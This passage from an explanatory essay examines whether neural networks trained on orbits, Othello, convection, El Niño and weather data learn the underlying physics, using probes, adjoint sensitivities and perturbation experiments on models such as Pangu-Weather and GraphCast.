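The paper's results on the board game Othello support the same conclusion. After training on 20 million games, the transformer's top prediction was a legal move more than 99% of the time. On the inductive bias probe, it was no better than an untrained transformer at treating identical boards alike (0.70 against 0.71), and worse at telling different boards apart (0.62 against 0.84). But when the researchers fine-tuned both transformers to judge which colour had more tiles on the board, the one trained on games was 96% accurate, compared with 75% for the other. The trained transformer must have held useful information about the board, despite its poor scores on the probe.

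Vafa and colleagues also found a likely reason for the poor score. The Othello models tended to treat two different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to draw the board, it often drew the wrong board but with exactly the right legal moves. Knowing the legal moves is enough to predict the next move, just as an ellipse may be enough to predict a planet's next position.

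The probe therefore gives good evidence about a model's default assumptions when it has little data, and weaker evidence about everything the network contains. It would help to run the same fine-tuning on a transformer known to compute forces. If that transformer also failed, the test would be too harsh. The oracle can't serve as this control because it received the state directly instead of inferring it from an orbit.

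### Training that does recover a force law

Lemos and colleagues had already recovered Newton's law from a neural network, using 30 years of NASA data on the sun, the planets and their larger moons. They built Newton's second and third laws of motion into the network, but left it to learn how the force depends on mass and distance. One component computed a force for each pair of bodies. The network applied that force to the two bodies in opposite directions, added up the forces on each body, and divided the total by a learned number that served as the body's mass. Symbolic regression on that component tested over 100 million formulas, and the highest-scoring one had the form of Newton's law of gravitation.

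The formula predicted the orbits more accurately than the network it came from. It differed from the network's calculations where those were wrong, so it described the planets better than it described the network.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, tried to get a force law from a transformer with much less built in. They first blamed the 7,000 bins. Each bin starts as an unrelated list of numbers, so the network has to learn which bins are neighbours. In Vafa and colleagues' released model, a linear probe could read the coordinates from these lists with an R² of only 0.86. Liu and colleagues argue that a network without accurate positions can't compute distances, let alone forces. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same model predicts positions almost perfectly and so must represent them well in some form. Liu and colleagues accept that this form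 might be one that a linear probe misses.

They replaced the bins with continuous coordinates, and added noise to the inputs during training so that the network learned to correct small errors. In their simplified simulations this improved the forecasts, but the network still favoured ellipses over forces. What changed that was the *context length*, the number of past positions that the network receives:

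| Past positions | Probe's R² for the force | Probe's R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

The reason lies in the equation of motion. For a short time step Δt,

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2·r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)·Δt²

where r is the planet's position and a is its acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last term bends it. A network that sees only two positions has to work out something close to a(t) to forecast well, whereas a network that sees 100 can fit an ellipse through them.

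The ellipse-fitting network also made better forecasts, because a curve through many points is less sensitive to noise. Anyone who picked a model by its forecast score would have picked Kepler's method over Newton's. The researchers had to restrict the model to two positions to get Newton's method, and they chose that number because they knew Newtonian mechanics needs only two.

Liu and colleagues' evidence for forces comes from probes, which have the same limits here as in chess. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, found that a probe could read two hidden variables almost perfectly from a network with random weights, once the network was about 100 units wide. The force in Liu and colleagues' network might also be readable by accident, because every star in their simulations had the same mass, so the acceleration depended only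 on the planet's current position. The contrast between the two context lengths is some evidence against this, since both networks received that position, but the contrast doesn't show that the network uses the force it represents. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, built a deliberately faulty model of a balancing pole that had exactly the right internal state but predicted the wrong motion, and their probes still scored a perfect 1.

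In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, a third group, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), varied the original training but kept the fine-tuning fixed, which bears on whether fine-tuning was to blame. They trained several versions of a transformer about as large as the one in the original study, then fine-tuned each with 25 known forces per orbit. They measured how well each version's predicted forces pointed in the right direction, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation. The plain version averaged 0.34 and the best version averaged 0.54. The best version used positions relative to the star and had also learned to predict how its own internal state would change as the planet moved.

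The original training therefore seems to matter, although each average comes from a single training run. Even 0.54 is a low score, because the right answer is always an arrow from the planet to the star. Again, the version with the smallest forecast errors was not the one that learned forces best.

### Knowing the law in advance

Every forecast score was consistent with the claim that the original transformer had discovered gravity. The force test counted heavily against that claim, but only someone who already knew the law could have run it. Newton's formula supplied the true forces for fine-tuning, and Liu and colleagues used it to decide what to probe for. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa argues that success in cases where the truth is known would justify more faith in a model where it isn't. That is reasonable, but a model could pass the test on orbits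 and still rely on a shortcut in a field where the law is unknown.

Researchers in such a field could still run the probe on a theory they suspect to be true. A good score would show that the model extrapolates in line with the theory, but not that the theory is true. Where the equations are known, researchers can also test the model without fine-tuning it, by computing the correct sensitivities from the equations and comparing them with the model's.

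## Convection and El Niño: comparing a model's sensitivities with a reference

Meteorologists computed sensitivities from equations long before anyone forecast the weather with neural networks. They use an *adjoint model*, a program that works backwards through a simulation's derivatives, from one quantity in the forecast to the earlier conditions it depends on. If a network has learned to imitate a simulation, its sensitivities should match those from the simulation's adjoint.

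### Running the derivatives backwards

You can find out what a forecast depends on by changing a starting condition and rerunning the simulation. But Errico (1997), in *What Is an Adjoint Model?*, points out that each run shows the effect of only one change, and a weather model can have millions of starting values. An adjoint computes how sensitive the forecast is to each of them in a single backward run.

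A made-up two-step simulation shows how an adjoint works. The simulation computes evaporation from sea temperature, e = 2·T, and then rain from evaporation and wind, R = e·w. With T = 3 and w = 4, evaporation is 6 and rain is 24. The adjoint works backward from the rain. One more unit of evaporation would add 4 units of rain, and one more unit of wind would add 6. One more unit of sea temperature would add 2 units of evaporation, and so 2 × 4 = 8 units of rain.

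For a whole model, the rule is

∂J/∂aⱼ = Σₖ (∂bₖ/∂aⱼ)·(∂J/∂bₖ)

where a is the list of starting values, b is the list of final values and J is the forecast quantity of interest. The adjoint applies this rule to each step of the simulation in reverse order.

Errico's example is a storm that grew explosively over 24 hours in February 1982. J is the average rotation of the lower atmosphere in a box around the storm. The backward run took about as much computing as an ordinary forecast. According to the result, a 1°C change at the point most sensitive to temperature would affect J about nine times as much as a 1 metre per second change at the point most sensitive to wind.

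These sensitivities are exact only for tiny changes. In the made-up simulation, they give an increase of 14 units of rain when T and w both rise by 1, but the true increase is 16. When Errico made a large change to the storm's starting humidity, the sensitivities overestimated the effect by about a sixth. The approximation gets worse as the forecast gets longer, especially where rain is involved. Errico also warns that the place a forecast is most sensitive to isn't necessarily the most important one. A forecast can be very sensitive to a patch of ocean where nothing unusual is happening.

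A neural network is also a long sequence of simple steps. Training uses the same backward calculation, called backpropagation, to work out how to adjust the network's weights. Continuing the calculation back to the inputs gives the gradient, which lists the forecast's sensitivity to each input. This is the same kind of list that an adjoint produces, but for the network instead of the simulation.

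### Four networks trained on one simulated flow

In *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026) directly compared a model's sensitivities with a reference. They simulated Rayleigh–Bénard convection, a standard problem in fluid physics in which warm plumes rise and cooler fluid sinks between a hot plate below and a cold plate above. They ran the simulation in two dimensions from 70 random starting states, and used 50 of the runs for training and 20 for testing. They computed the reference sensitivities with a tool that generates adjoints automatically, described in *Fast automated adjoints for spectral PDE solvers* (2025).

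The networks learned only from this simulation, so its adjoint gives the correct sensitivities for the system they were forecasting. A comparison between an AI weather model and the adjoint of a separate physical model is harder to interpret, because the two models may also differ in resolution or in the processes they include.

The researchers trained four networks of different designs on the same data with the same objective. Each network predicts the next state of the flow, then uses that prediction as its next input. Over 100 steps, each network's average error stayed below about 12% of the size of the true state.

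They then chose a small target region and computed how its average temperature at step 20 depended on earlier temperatures and velocities. In the test run they show in detail, the adjoint's early sensitivities form a long band upstream of the target region, along the side of a plume that later drifts into the target.

To score each network's sensitivities ĝ against the adjoint's g, the researchers used the cosine similarity,

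C = ⟨ĝ, g⟩ / (‖ĝ‖·‖g‖)

which is 1 for the same pattern, 0 for no relation and −1 for the opposite pattern. They also computed the relative error ‖ĝ − g‖/‖g‖, which takes the size of the sensitivities into account.

| Network, from best to worst forecaster | Mean cosine similarity | Mean relative error of the sensitivities |
|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | about 0.8 | about 0.6 |
| Swin Transformer | about 0.3 | close to 2 |
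| AFNO | about 0.5 | about 1.4 |
| FNO | about 0.3 | close to 2 |

Unlike in the orbit experiments, the best forecaster also had the most accurate sensitivities. But the second-best forecaster, Swin Transformer, agreed with the adjoint no better than the worst forecaster did. Where the adjoint shows a continuous band, Swin Transformer's map has scattered patches of both signs, with little sensitivity along most of the true path. Three of the four networks had an average relative error above 1, which is worse than setting every sensitivity to zero.

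Chen and colleagues tested whether the gradients predict how the networks respond to real changes. A gradient describes only infinitely small changes, and a network's output could be so jagged that its gradient is a poor guide to anything larger. They made a set of larger changes to the starting state and ran them through the simulation and all four networks. Each network responded much as its own gradient predicted. The simulation also responded much as the adjoint predicted, except to the largest changes. The networks' gradients therefore described the networks' behavior accurately, but not the flow's.

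Swin Transformer thus passes the first two checks and fails the third. Its forecasts are reliable and its gradient correctly describes its own behaviour, but it doesn't respond to changes as the flow does. This failure also matters when forecasters estimate uncertainty, which they often do by running a model from many slightly different starting states. A network with the wrong sensitivities will spread those runs out incorrectly.

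This can happen because training rewards a network for predicting the states that occur, and only indirectly constrains how its prediction changes when the input changes. The rainfall record also constrained the forecasters' sensitivities only indirectly, so A and B fitted it equally well with different ones.

Chen and colleagues found the same separation between networks when they used other target regions and longer forecasts. They only hypothesise that some designs preserve local pathways through the flow better than others, because the networks may also differ in size and in how training went. The experiment shows that a network can forecast accurately and still have poor sensitivities, but it used only one idealised flow, so we can't tell from it how often this happens.

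### References for attributions as well

Higgs and colleagues worked with a much smaller system, which let them compute references for attributions as well as sensitivities. In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz reduced a model of convection to three equations:

dx/dt = σ(y − x)

dy/dt = x(ρ − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − βz

Here x describes how fast the fluid turns over, y and z describe temperature differences, and the constants are σ = 10, ρ = 28 and β = 8/3. Over time, the state traces two lobes shaped like a butterfly's wings. It circles one lobe for a while and then crosses to the other. Near the crossing, where x and y are close to zero, a tiny change in the state can determine which lobe it enters next.

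The researchers trained a network to forecast the state 0.25 time units ahead, which it did with an R² of 0.9999. To get the reference sensitivities, they differentiated the equations. A small change (δx, δy, δz) to the state evolves as

dδx/dt = σ(δy − δx)

dδy/dt = (ρ − z)·δx − δy − x·δz

dδz/dt = y·δx + x·δy − β·δz

Solving these equations over 0.25 time units shows how each of the three forecast values depends on each of the three starting values. The result is a *reference explanation*, a correct answer calculated from the equations without using the network.

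To compute attributions, they applied the formulas from common attribution methods to the equations instead of to a network. In the table, f is the forecast, xᵢ is an input and xᵢ′ is its baseline value.

| Type of explanation | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | ∂f/∂xᵢ | How much would the forecast change if this input changed slightly? |
| Attribution with a built-in baseline of zero | xᵢ·∂f/∂xᵢ | Roughly how much does this input add, compared with an input of zero? |
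| Attribution with a chosen baseline | (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × the average of ∂f/∂xᵢ on a straight path from the baseline to the input | How much of the difference from the baseline forecast is due to this input? |

In a test of seven explanation methods, each type agreed best with its own reference. The sizes of a method's scores typically correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching reference, but only at 0.19 to 0.33 with a mismatched one. The exception was a method that counts only positive contributions.

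The crossing region shows why the types of explanation disagree. Sensitivity to x and y is highest there, because a small change in either can move the state to the other lobe. Attribution with a baseline of zero gives them almost no credit, because they are already close to zero. Both explanations are right, so the low agreement between methods that Sarpong and Commey cite is not enough to show that any of the methods has failed.

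Confusing the two questions can still lead to mistakes. *Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product* (Hui, Abbot and Webber, 2026) gives the example f = x1 − x2 with inputs (1, −1) and a baseline of zero. The forecast is 2, and standard attribution methods credit each input with 1. Someone who took these credits to mean that raising either input increases f, and raised both equally, would not change f.

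Higgs and colleagues also found that the network's explanations agreed least with the references in the stable parts of the lobes, where it forecast best, and better in the crossing region, where it forecast worse. The likely reason is that small errors don't grow much in the stable parts, so a network can have the wrong sensitivities there and still forecast well. The type of network they used approximates a curved surface by joining many flat pieces, which can all lie close to the true surface even if some tilt the wrong way.

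The researchers take the better agreement in the crossing region as a sign that the network had learned the dynamics there, but the scoring may account for part of it. Agreement rose where one direction of change had a much larger effect than the others, and an explanation that gets this direction right will score well there even if it gets the rest wrong. The dominance of one direction was also fairly weakly correlated with forecast error (0.23). Even the weaker conclusion is useful, because a forecaster's best forecasts aren't necessarily the ones with the most trustworthy explanations.

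### El Niño without a reference

El Niño is a warming of the tropical Pacific that typically returns every two to seven years and affects weather around the world. Forecasters track it with the Niño 3.4 index, which measures how far the sea-surface temperature in part of the central Pacific is from normal. Traditional models can usefully forecast the index about a year ahead. According to *Distillation and Interpretability of Ensemble Forecasts of ENSO Phase using Entropic Learning* (2026), deep-learning models can do so 18 months or more ahead. Explanations of those models have often confirmed known *precursors* (conditions that tend to come before an El Niño) and have sometimes pointed to mechanisms that scientists had missed or underrated.

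*Towards Long-Range ENSO Prediction with an Explainable Deep Learning Model* (Chen, Cui and colleagues, 2025) presents one such network, CTEFNet, which takes 12 months of data on nine ocean and atmosphere variables and forecasts the index for the next 24 months. The researchers trained it on simulations from 18 climate models and tested it on the years 1980–2021, where it had useful skill up to 20 months ahead. They then averaged its gradients over 11 El Niños and concluded from the resulting maps that interactions between oceans "may be far more critical" to El Niño's peak than scientists had recognised.

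That claim about what drives El Niño is inferred from what drives the forecast. Two of those researchers, Chen and Zhan, also worked on the convection study, which states that reading gradients in this way assumes a skilful network has learned the right sensitivities, and that the convection results show this assumption to be unsafe. CTEFNet has no matching adjoint to serve as a reference, so Chen and colleagues used three substitutes.

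They first checked whether the map was stable across events. They kept only the places where the average gradient over the 11 El Niños differed from zero at the 5% significance level. The main patterns remained when they left out each of the strong events of 1982–83, 1997–98 and 2015–16 in turn, so none of those events alone had produced the map. But all 11 gradients come from the same trained network. Forecasters A and B would both pass this test because their sensitivities never change, although at most one of them can be right about the rain. Retraining CTEFNet from different random starting weights to see whether the same map appeared would be more informative.

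They also compared the gradients with the network's response to larger changes. For each event, they altered sea temperature and wind in the eastern tropical Pacific, the North Tropical Atlantic and the tropical Indian Ocean, following the patterns observed at the time. The forecasts changed about as much as the gradients predicted, which is good evidence that the gradients are faithful to the network. It isn't evidence about how the Pacific itself behaves, because all four convection networks passed the same kind of test, including the two with a cosine similarity of only 0.3.

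Only the comparison with known precursors uses evidence from outside the network. About nine months before an El Niño, the forecast rises if the eastern Pacific is warmer or if winds over the tropical Pacific blow more strongly from the west. This fits the Bjerknes feedback, in which warm water in the east weakens the trade winds, and weaker trade winds let more warm water flow east. The forecast also rises if the North Tropical Atlantic is cooler, a condition many researchers regard as another precursor. Chen and colleagues describe this agreement as consistency with established science, not direct validation.

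The way researchers choose networks weakens this evidence further. A Swin Transformer forecast the index about as well as CTEFNet, but its gradients had no clear physical meaning, and CTEFNet's developers counted this against it. *Explore the Ideology of Deep Learning in ENSO Forecasts* (2026) describes an attempt to explain Ham and colleagues' well-known El Niño network. At first the explanation showed nothing meaningful, because the gradients shrank almost to zero as they passed back through the network, so the researchers revised the network and explained the new version. The revision was reasonable, since it also improved the forecasts. But if researchers repair or reject networks until the maps make sense, some of the agreement with known precursors comes from that selection.

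### A disputed precursor

The known precursors may also be wrong. *Spurious North Tropical Atlantic precursors to El Niño* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) argues that the North Tropical Atlantic doesn't help to cause El Niño. El Niño peaks in winter and warms this part of the Atlantic about four months later. When the Pacific follows a roughly two-year cycle, La Niña comes about 12 months after El Niño. The warm Atlantic therefore comes about eight months before La Niña, even if it has no effect on La Niña. Likewise, a cool Atlantic comes about eight months before El Niño.

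One test of this imposed a regular two-year cycle on the Pacific in a climate model, so that the Atlantic could not influence it. Atlantic temperatures still appeared to predict the Pacific eight months ahead. With a four-year cycle, the apparent lead was about 20 months. Similarly, the lead in observations was about 20 months before the early 1990s and eight months afterward, when the Pacific's cycle was shorter.

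Other researchers disagree. Jo and Ham (2023), in *Enhanced joint impact of western hemispheric precursors increases extreme El Niño frequency*, describe spring temperatures in the region as a known trigger of El Niño and La Niña. *North Atlantic oscillation controls multidecadal changes in the North Tropical Atlantic−Pacific connection* also treats the region as a potential precursor but notes that the relationship has varied over the decades.

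CTEFNet's gradients can't settle the dispute, because the network could have learned the Atlantic signal from its training data whether the Atlantic influences the Pacific or only reflects Pacific conditions from the winter before. Chen and colleagues count the signal as agreement with established science and don't discuss the objection. If Zhang and colleagues are right, this part of the map is evidence that the network uses the Atlantic as a stand-in for those earlier Pacific conditions.

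### A driver nobody knew of

None of the three substitutes could confirm an unknown driver of El Niño. Suppose CTEFNet's map highlighted a patch of ocean that helps to cause El Niño but that no theory mentions. The patch could pass the tests of stability and of response to larger changes, but so could a patch that mattered only to the network. The comparison with known precursors couldn't confirm it either, because it wouldn't be among them.

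If a map correctly shows the known precursors, that is a small reason to trust the rest of it, but the convection maps show the risk. FNO's map included part of the true band of sensitivity, along with small-scale structure that wasn't in the adjoint's map. An expert who knew only about the band could have recognised it and mistaken the false structure for a discovery.

Hui and colleagues offer a more promising test. They trained networks on output from the Zebiak–Cane model, a simplified physical model of El Niño from the 1980s, and explained the forecasts with a method that combines gradients from across the training data instead of using the gradient at a single point. For one extreme El Niño, forecast 10 months ahead, the resulting map highlighted the depth of the warm upper layer of water along the equator, as an established theory predicts. It also highlighted part of the southeastern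 Pacific, which the simplest version of the theory doesn't predict.

They then nudged the physical model in the direction of the map. Starting from near-normal conditions, this generally produced a strong El Niño 10 months later, and nudging in the opposite direction could prevent one. This tests more than faithfulness, because a pattern that mattered only to the network would have had little effect on the physical model. The test doesn't require a theory of which patterns are plausible, so it could in principle confirm a driver nobody knew about.

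Nudging the whole pattern would confirm a driver only in the Zebiak–Cane model, and Hui and colleagues warn that the unexpected area may be specific to that model. The test also wouldn't show whether this area contributes to the result. To find out, researchers could nudge the area alone and compare the effect with that of an equally large nudge elsewhere. If nudging the area had a clear effect, they could repeat the experiment in climate models built on different assumptions, since they can't nudge the real Pacific.

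## Weather: experiments on a model's inputs and outputs

Meteorologists know from theory, observations and decades of simulation how the atmosphere responds to certain disturbances, even though they can't impose them on the real atmosphere. For example, steady heating in the tropics sends waves towards the poles, and a young hurricane dissipates without moisture. Researchers can impose the same disturbances on an AI weather model and check whether its forecast responds in the known way. For known processes, this tests whether the model behaves like the real atmosphere without needing any explanation tool.

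### How the models learn, and how well they forecast

GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model, is a typical example. It learned from ERA5, a *reanalysis*, which is a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts* (2026) describes the training. GraphCast takes the two most recent states of the atmosphere and predicts the state six hours later. To forecast further ahead, it uses its own prediction as the next input. Training on the years 1979–2017 minimised the average of

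w·a·(x̂ − x)²

where x̂ is a predicted value, x is the ERA5 value, a allows for the area of the grid cell, and w is a weight for the variable and its height in the atmosphere. The training forecasts began at one step and grew to 12 steps, or three days.

This formula doesn't reward forecasts for obeying the laws of physics, so GraphCast could only learn those laws from the data. *PhysMetrics.Weather* (Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues, 2026) explains that the formula also encourages blurring. A storm forecast in the wrong place counts as two errors, one where the storm occurred and one where it was forecast, so a model can score better by forecasting a smooth average of the possibilities.

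Current global AI models rival or exceed physical ones in skill, according to Diggikar, Halem and Raman (2026) in *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency*. *GraphCast* (2022) reported that its model beat the most accurate operational system of its kind on 90% of 1,380 targets and produced a 10-day forecast in under a minute. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run its own AI model, AIFS, operationally since February 2025. But the more detailed AI models that cover a single region generally still forecast extreme weather less well than their physical counterparts, according to Pasquini, Baatsen and colleagues (2026) in *Assessing the ability of a stretched-grid deep-learning weather prediction model*.

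### Four experiments on Pangu-Weather

Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, started this line of work with Pangu-Weather, another model trained on ERA5. They began from an average state of the atmosphere for the season. Left alone, Pangu-Weather would change this state at the first step, so they subtracted that change every time:

x(t+1) = N(x(t)) − [N(x̄) − x̄] + h

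Here N is the model's forecast, x̄ is the average state and h is any steady heating the researchers add. Without a disturbance, the atmosphere stays at x̄, so anything that develops is due to the disturbance.

This is a strong test because the inputs are unlike the training data. The average state is smoother than any real day's weather, and no real day has just one isolated disturbance. A network that worked by recalling similar weather maps would have no close match to recall. Physics also limits how fast a disturbance can spread, but nothing in the training explicitly imposed that limit. In all four experiments, the disturbance spread outwards from its source, although Hakim and Masanam had expected a local change to alter the weather all over the globe at once.

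The heating experiment warmed the air around Indonesia by 0.1°C a day. Near the heating, air converged along the equator and a rotating circulation formed on each side of it, a pattern theorists had worked out decades earlier. A train of highs and lows then spread into both hemispheres and was stronger in the winter hemisphere, as theory predicts.

For the cyclone, the researchers placed a trough of low pressure high in the winter atmosphere east of Japan. Within two days, a storm formed at the surface east of the trough. By the fourth day, it lay almost directly below the trough, as mature storms do. When the researchers repeated the experiment with the average summer atmosphere, the storms were much weaker.

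In the third experiment, the researchers changed only the pressure field, lowering the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, about 5.5 km up, by as much as 100 metres in one area. They left wind and temperature unchanged. In the real atmosphere, air would start flowing towards this area of low pressure, and the Earth's rotation would turn it until it blew around the low. Pangu-Weather predicted winds of about 5 metres per second blowing inwards after one hour. After three hours, the winds had doubled in speed and turned clockwise. After six, they blew nearly parallel to the contours of the low, which had partly filled in. Pangu-Weather consists of four networks trained separately for steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours, so these three predictions came from three different networks.

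In the hurricane experiment, the researchers added areas of low pressure to the tropical Atlantic in late summer. Lows less than about 5 hPa deep did not intensify, but deeper ones intensified quickly and moved northwest, as real hurricanes do. A storm that grew rapidly in an earlier run decayed when the researchers removed all the moisture from the starting state. Pangu-Weather's hurricane forecast therefore depends on moisture, as real hurricanes do.

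The pressure experiment is more convincing than the cyclone and hurricane experiments because it used a deep low with no wind around it, which hardly ever occurs outside the tropics. For the cyclone and the hurricane, Hakim and Masanam calculated the starting disturbances from the winds, temperatures and humidities that usually accompany low pressure at that place. Those disturbances were therefore typical of the record, even though the atmosphere around them wasn't.

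Hakim and Masanam also compared the results with textbook outcomes and did not run the same experiments in a physical model. They describe the agreement as qualitative, "if not quantitative". Some of the gradual spreading could come from a network's design, which may limit how far information travels in one step. An untrained copy of Pangu-Weather would be a useful control for this effect.

### Tiny errors that don't grow

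The results are worse for much smaller disturbances. In 2023, Selz and Craig found that Pangu-Weather doesn't reproduce the butterfly effect, which in detailed physical simulations starts inside storm clouds and makes even planet-wide weather patterns unpredictable after about two weeks.

Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, extended the test to six AI models, including GraphCast. They ran each model from five starting states that differed by a thousandth of the usual uncertainty. They compared the results mainly with a physical model whose 2.5 km grid is fine enough to simulate large storm clouds directly. None of the AI models reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. In some, the differences did not grow quickly at first. In others they did, but the growth came from numerical noise, and for some models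 it depended on which type of processor did the calculation.

Summary statistics can mislead. The noisy models, for example, had rapid error growth and an apparent limit to predictability, both signs of the butterfly effect, but for a reason unrelated to the atmosphere.

Selz and Craig think the training data is the likely cause, because the models' size and design made little difference. The failure hardly affects forecast scores today, because the butterfly effect would matter only if forecasters reduced the errors in their starting states to about a tenth of their present size.

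Higgs and colleagues describe work by Vonich and Hakim, who used GraphCast's gradients to correct its starting states and cut the error of its 10-day forecasts by 86%. *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model* (2025) explains the method, which adjusts the starting state until the forecast best reproduces the weather that followed. Because the method needs data on that later weather, it can't be used to make a real forecast. The result might mean that better observations would let forecasters predict the weather much further ahead than two weeks. It might also mean that GraphCast makes the atmosphere look too predictable because small errors don't grow in the model as they should. Starting a physical model from the corrected states would help to decide between these explanations. If its forecasts improved as much, the corrections would probably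 have made the starting states more accurate, not just compensated for GraphCast's own errors.

### Wind and pressure in a severe storm

Pangu-Weather brought wind and pressure into balance in a smooth, average atmosphere. Pasquini and colleagues checked whether another model, Bris, kept them in balance during Poly, a severe storm that hit the Netherlands in July 2023. Bris is a Norwegian model with a 2.5 km grid over northern Europe, and it had trained on only 3.3 years of data at that resolution, in which storms like Poly were rare or absent.

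Real storms depart from perfect balance, so a departure alone isn't an error. The researchers compared Bris's departures with those of a physical model at the same resolution and those in the *analyses*, the best estimates of the actual weather, which Bris had been trained on. Bris departed much further than both for several balances, although its average forecast errors were relatively small.

They trace this mainly to fine-scale noise in Bris's output. Noise that barely affects the average error can ruin a balance, because balances depend on differences between neighbouring points. The wind that would balance a slope in a pressure surface is

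v = (g/f)·(Δz/Δx)

where g is gravity, f measures the effect of the Earth's rotation at that latitude, and Δz is the change in the surface's height over a distance Δx. Over the Netherlands, an error of one metre between points 2.5 km apart changes v by about 34 metres per second, which is hurricane force. The researchers repeated their calculations on smoothed fields for this reason. Noise of this kind is a real fault, especially for anyone who wants to work out from the forecast why the wind strengthened. It is weaker evidence that Bris gets the storm's large-scale motion wrong, and the study covers only one storm.

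Two benchmarks from 2026 turn such checks into standard scores. Kasteleyn and colleagues' PhysMetrics.Weather has nine measures, including whether the total mass of dry air stays constant, and the scale at which a forecast has lost half the energy of its winds. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ExtremePhysBench*, scored six AI models and an American physical model on 820 episodes of extreme weather from 2022 to 2025. They used 25 quantities that combine several variables or locations, such as how fast winds bring moisture into an area. Each quantity gets a score of

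100·exp[−(E/S)²]

where E is its error compared with ERA5 and S is a fixed scale for that quantity. Two forecasts of the tropical cyclone Meari had errors within 10% of each other on all 15 ordinary measures, but their overall physics scores differed by 9.51 points.

The benchmark can also show which part of a process a model gets right. In heavy rain, GraphCast was best at predicting the amount of water vapour in the air, while another model, FengWu, was best at predicting how the winds carried it and brought it together. Explaining why so much rain fell in one place requires both the amount of vapour and its movement.

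But these benchmarks mostly extend the check on reliability. They compare more features of the forecast with the reference, including relations between variables, without testing how the model produced them. A model could score well by learning which winds and moisture usually occur together, even if it doesn't respond correctly when one changes.

### Correcting one variable

Diggikar and colleagues tested how changing one variable in an AI weather model affects the others. They ran four models for 60 days from February 2023. After 30 days, the forecasts had drifted so far from the actual weather that their errors had stopped growing. Every six hours from then on, they replaced one variable, such as temperature, with its value from a reanalysis. If a model has learned how temperature and wind are connected, replacing the temperature should bring its winds closer to the real ones.

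| Model | Overall effect on the variables left uncorrected |
|---|---|
| Prithvi WxC | 52.2% |
| Aurora | 46.2% |
| FourCastNet | 42.6% |
| GraphCast | 20.5% |

GraphCast also became unstable when the researchers corrected temperature at all 37 of its levels, so they had to leave out the top 11, where the air is thinnest. The correct temperatures made the rest of the forecast much worse. But replacing a whole field at once creates an abrupt mismatch with the other fields, so the instability doesn't necessarily mean that GraphCast mishandles ordinary weather.

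The response of the winds doesn't prove that a model has learned dynamics, either. Outside the tropics, large-scale winds closely follow differences in temperature, so a network could fill in the usual wind for each temperature pattern. Near the equator this relation doesn't hold, and a model has to infer the wind largely from how temperatures change over time. Aurora and Prithvi WxC still improved their tropical winds, which is harder to explain as filling in the usual wind.

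Diggikar and colleagues say that this confirms a 1969 conjecture by Jule Charney and others that temperature histories determine the winds at all latitudes. A later experiment with a more detailed physical model had cast doubt on the conjecture, because tropical winds improved much only if the temperatures were unrealistically accurate. The main AI experiments used temperatures without added errors, so their results are compatible with both the conjecture and the later experiment. Giving a modern physical model the same corrections would help show how large the response should be.

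### GraphCast's sensitivities against a physical model's

Sensitivities allow a more detailed comparison. *Exploring the Use of Machine Learning Weather Models in Data Assimilation* (Tian, Holdaway and Kleist, 2024) compared GraphCast's sensitivities with those of MPAS-A, a physical model with an adjoint (a program that traces a forecast back to the conditions it depends on). The paper also tested NeuralGCM, which combines a physical simulation of large-scale airflow with a network for smaller processes such as clouds.

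They first confirmed that they had calculated GraphCast's sensitivities correctly, by checking that two calculations that should give the same number agreed to 15 digits. They then changed the wind at one point in the core of a jet stream. After six hours, both GraphCast and MPAS-A showed a wave downstream, but GraphCast also showed a strong response at the original point. This second response makes little physical sense, because a jet of 50 metres per second carries air more than 1,000 km in six hours. One possible cause is that GraphCast calculates each new state by adding a predicted change to the old one, so an odd value stays where it was unless the network has learned to cancel it.

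Running the calculation backwards, they asked how the temperature at one point depended on conditions six hours earlier:

| Earlier condition | GraphCast | MPAS-A |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Matters only at the same point | Matters upstream, in a wave pattern |
| East–west wind | Similar upstream pattern, but noisier, with a spike at the same point | Smooth upstream pattern |
| Humidity | Matters upstream, about ten times as much as in MPAS-A | Matters upstream |

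NeuralGCM showed a reasonable upstream pattern, with noise at various heights. Higgs and colleagues report much the same findings from the study's 2026 journal version.

MPAS-A is an imperfect reference because its adjoint leaves out processes such as convection and radiation, while GraphCast's sensitivities include whatever the network learned about them. Humidity affects temperature partly through these processes, so GraphCast's stronger response to humidity might be more accurate. The omissions are less likely to explain why GraphCast lacks the upstream pattern for temperature, because that pattern arises from large-scale motion, which the adjoint includes.

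Other comparisons are more favourable. Higgs and colleagues describe Baño-Medina and colleagues' study of Storm Xynthia, in which an AI model and a physical adjoint both traced the storm's winds back to the same narrow band of moist air. Doyle and Lloveras (2026), in *Machine Learning Forecast Sensitivity*, cite correlations of 0.7 or more between AI sensitivities and physical adjoints in over 100 cases, for forecasts of about 48 hours.

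Both sets of findings can be right. Tian and colleagues looked at one point over six hours, where a leftover spike stands out. The Xynthia study looked at winds over the whole Bay of Biscay, where the effects of single points partly average out. A correlation of 0.7 also allows for large errors, because one map accounts for about half the variation in the other, and the correlation doesn't measure any overall difference in size.

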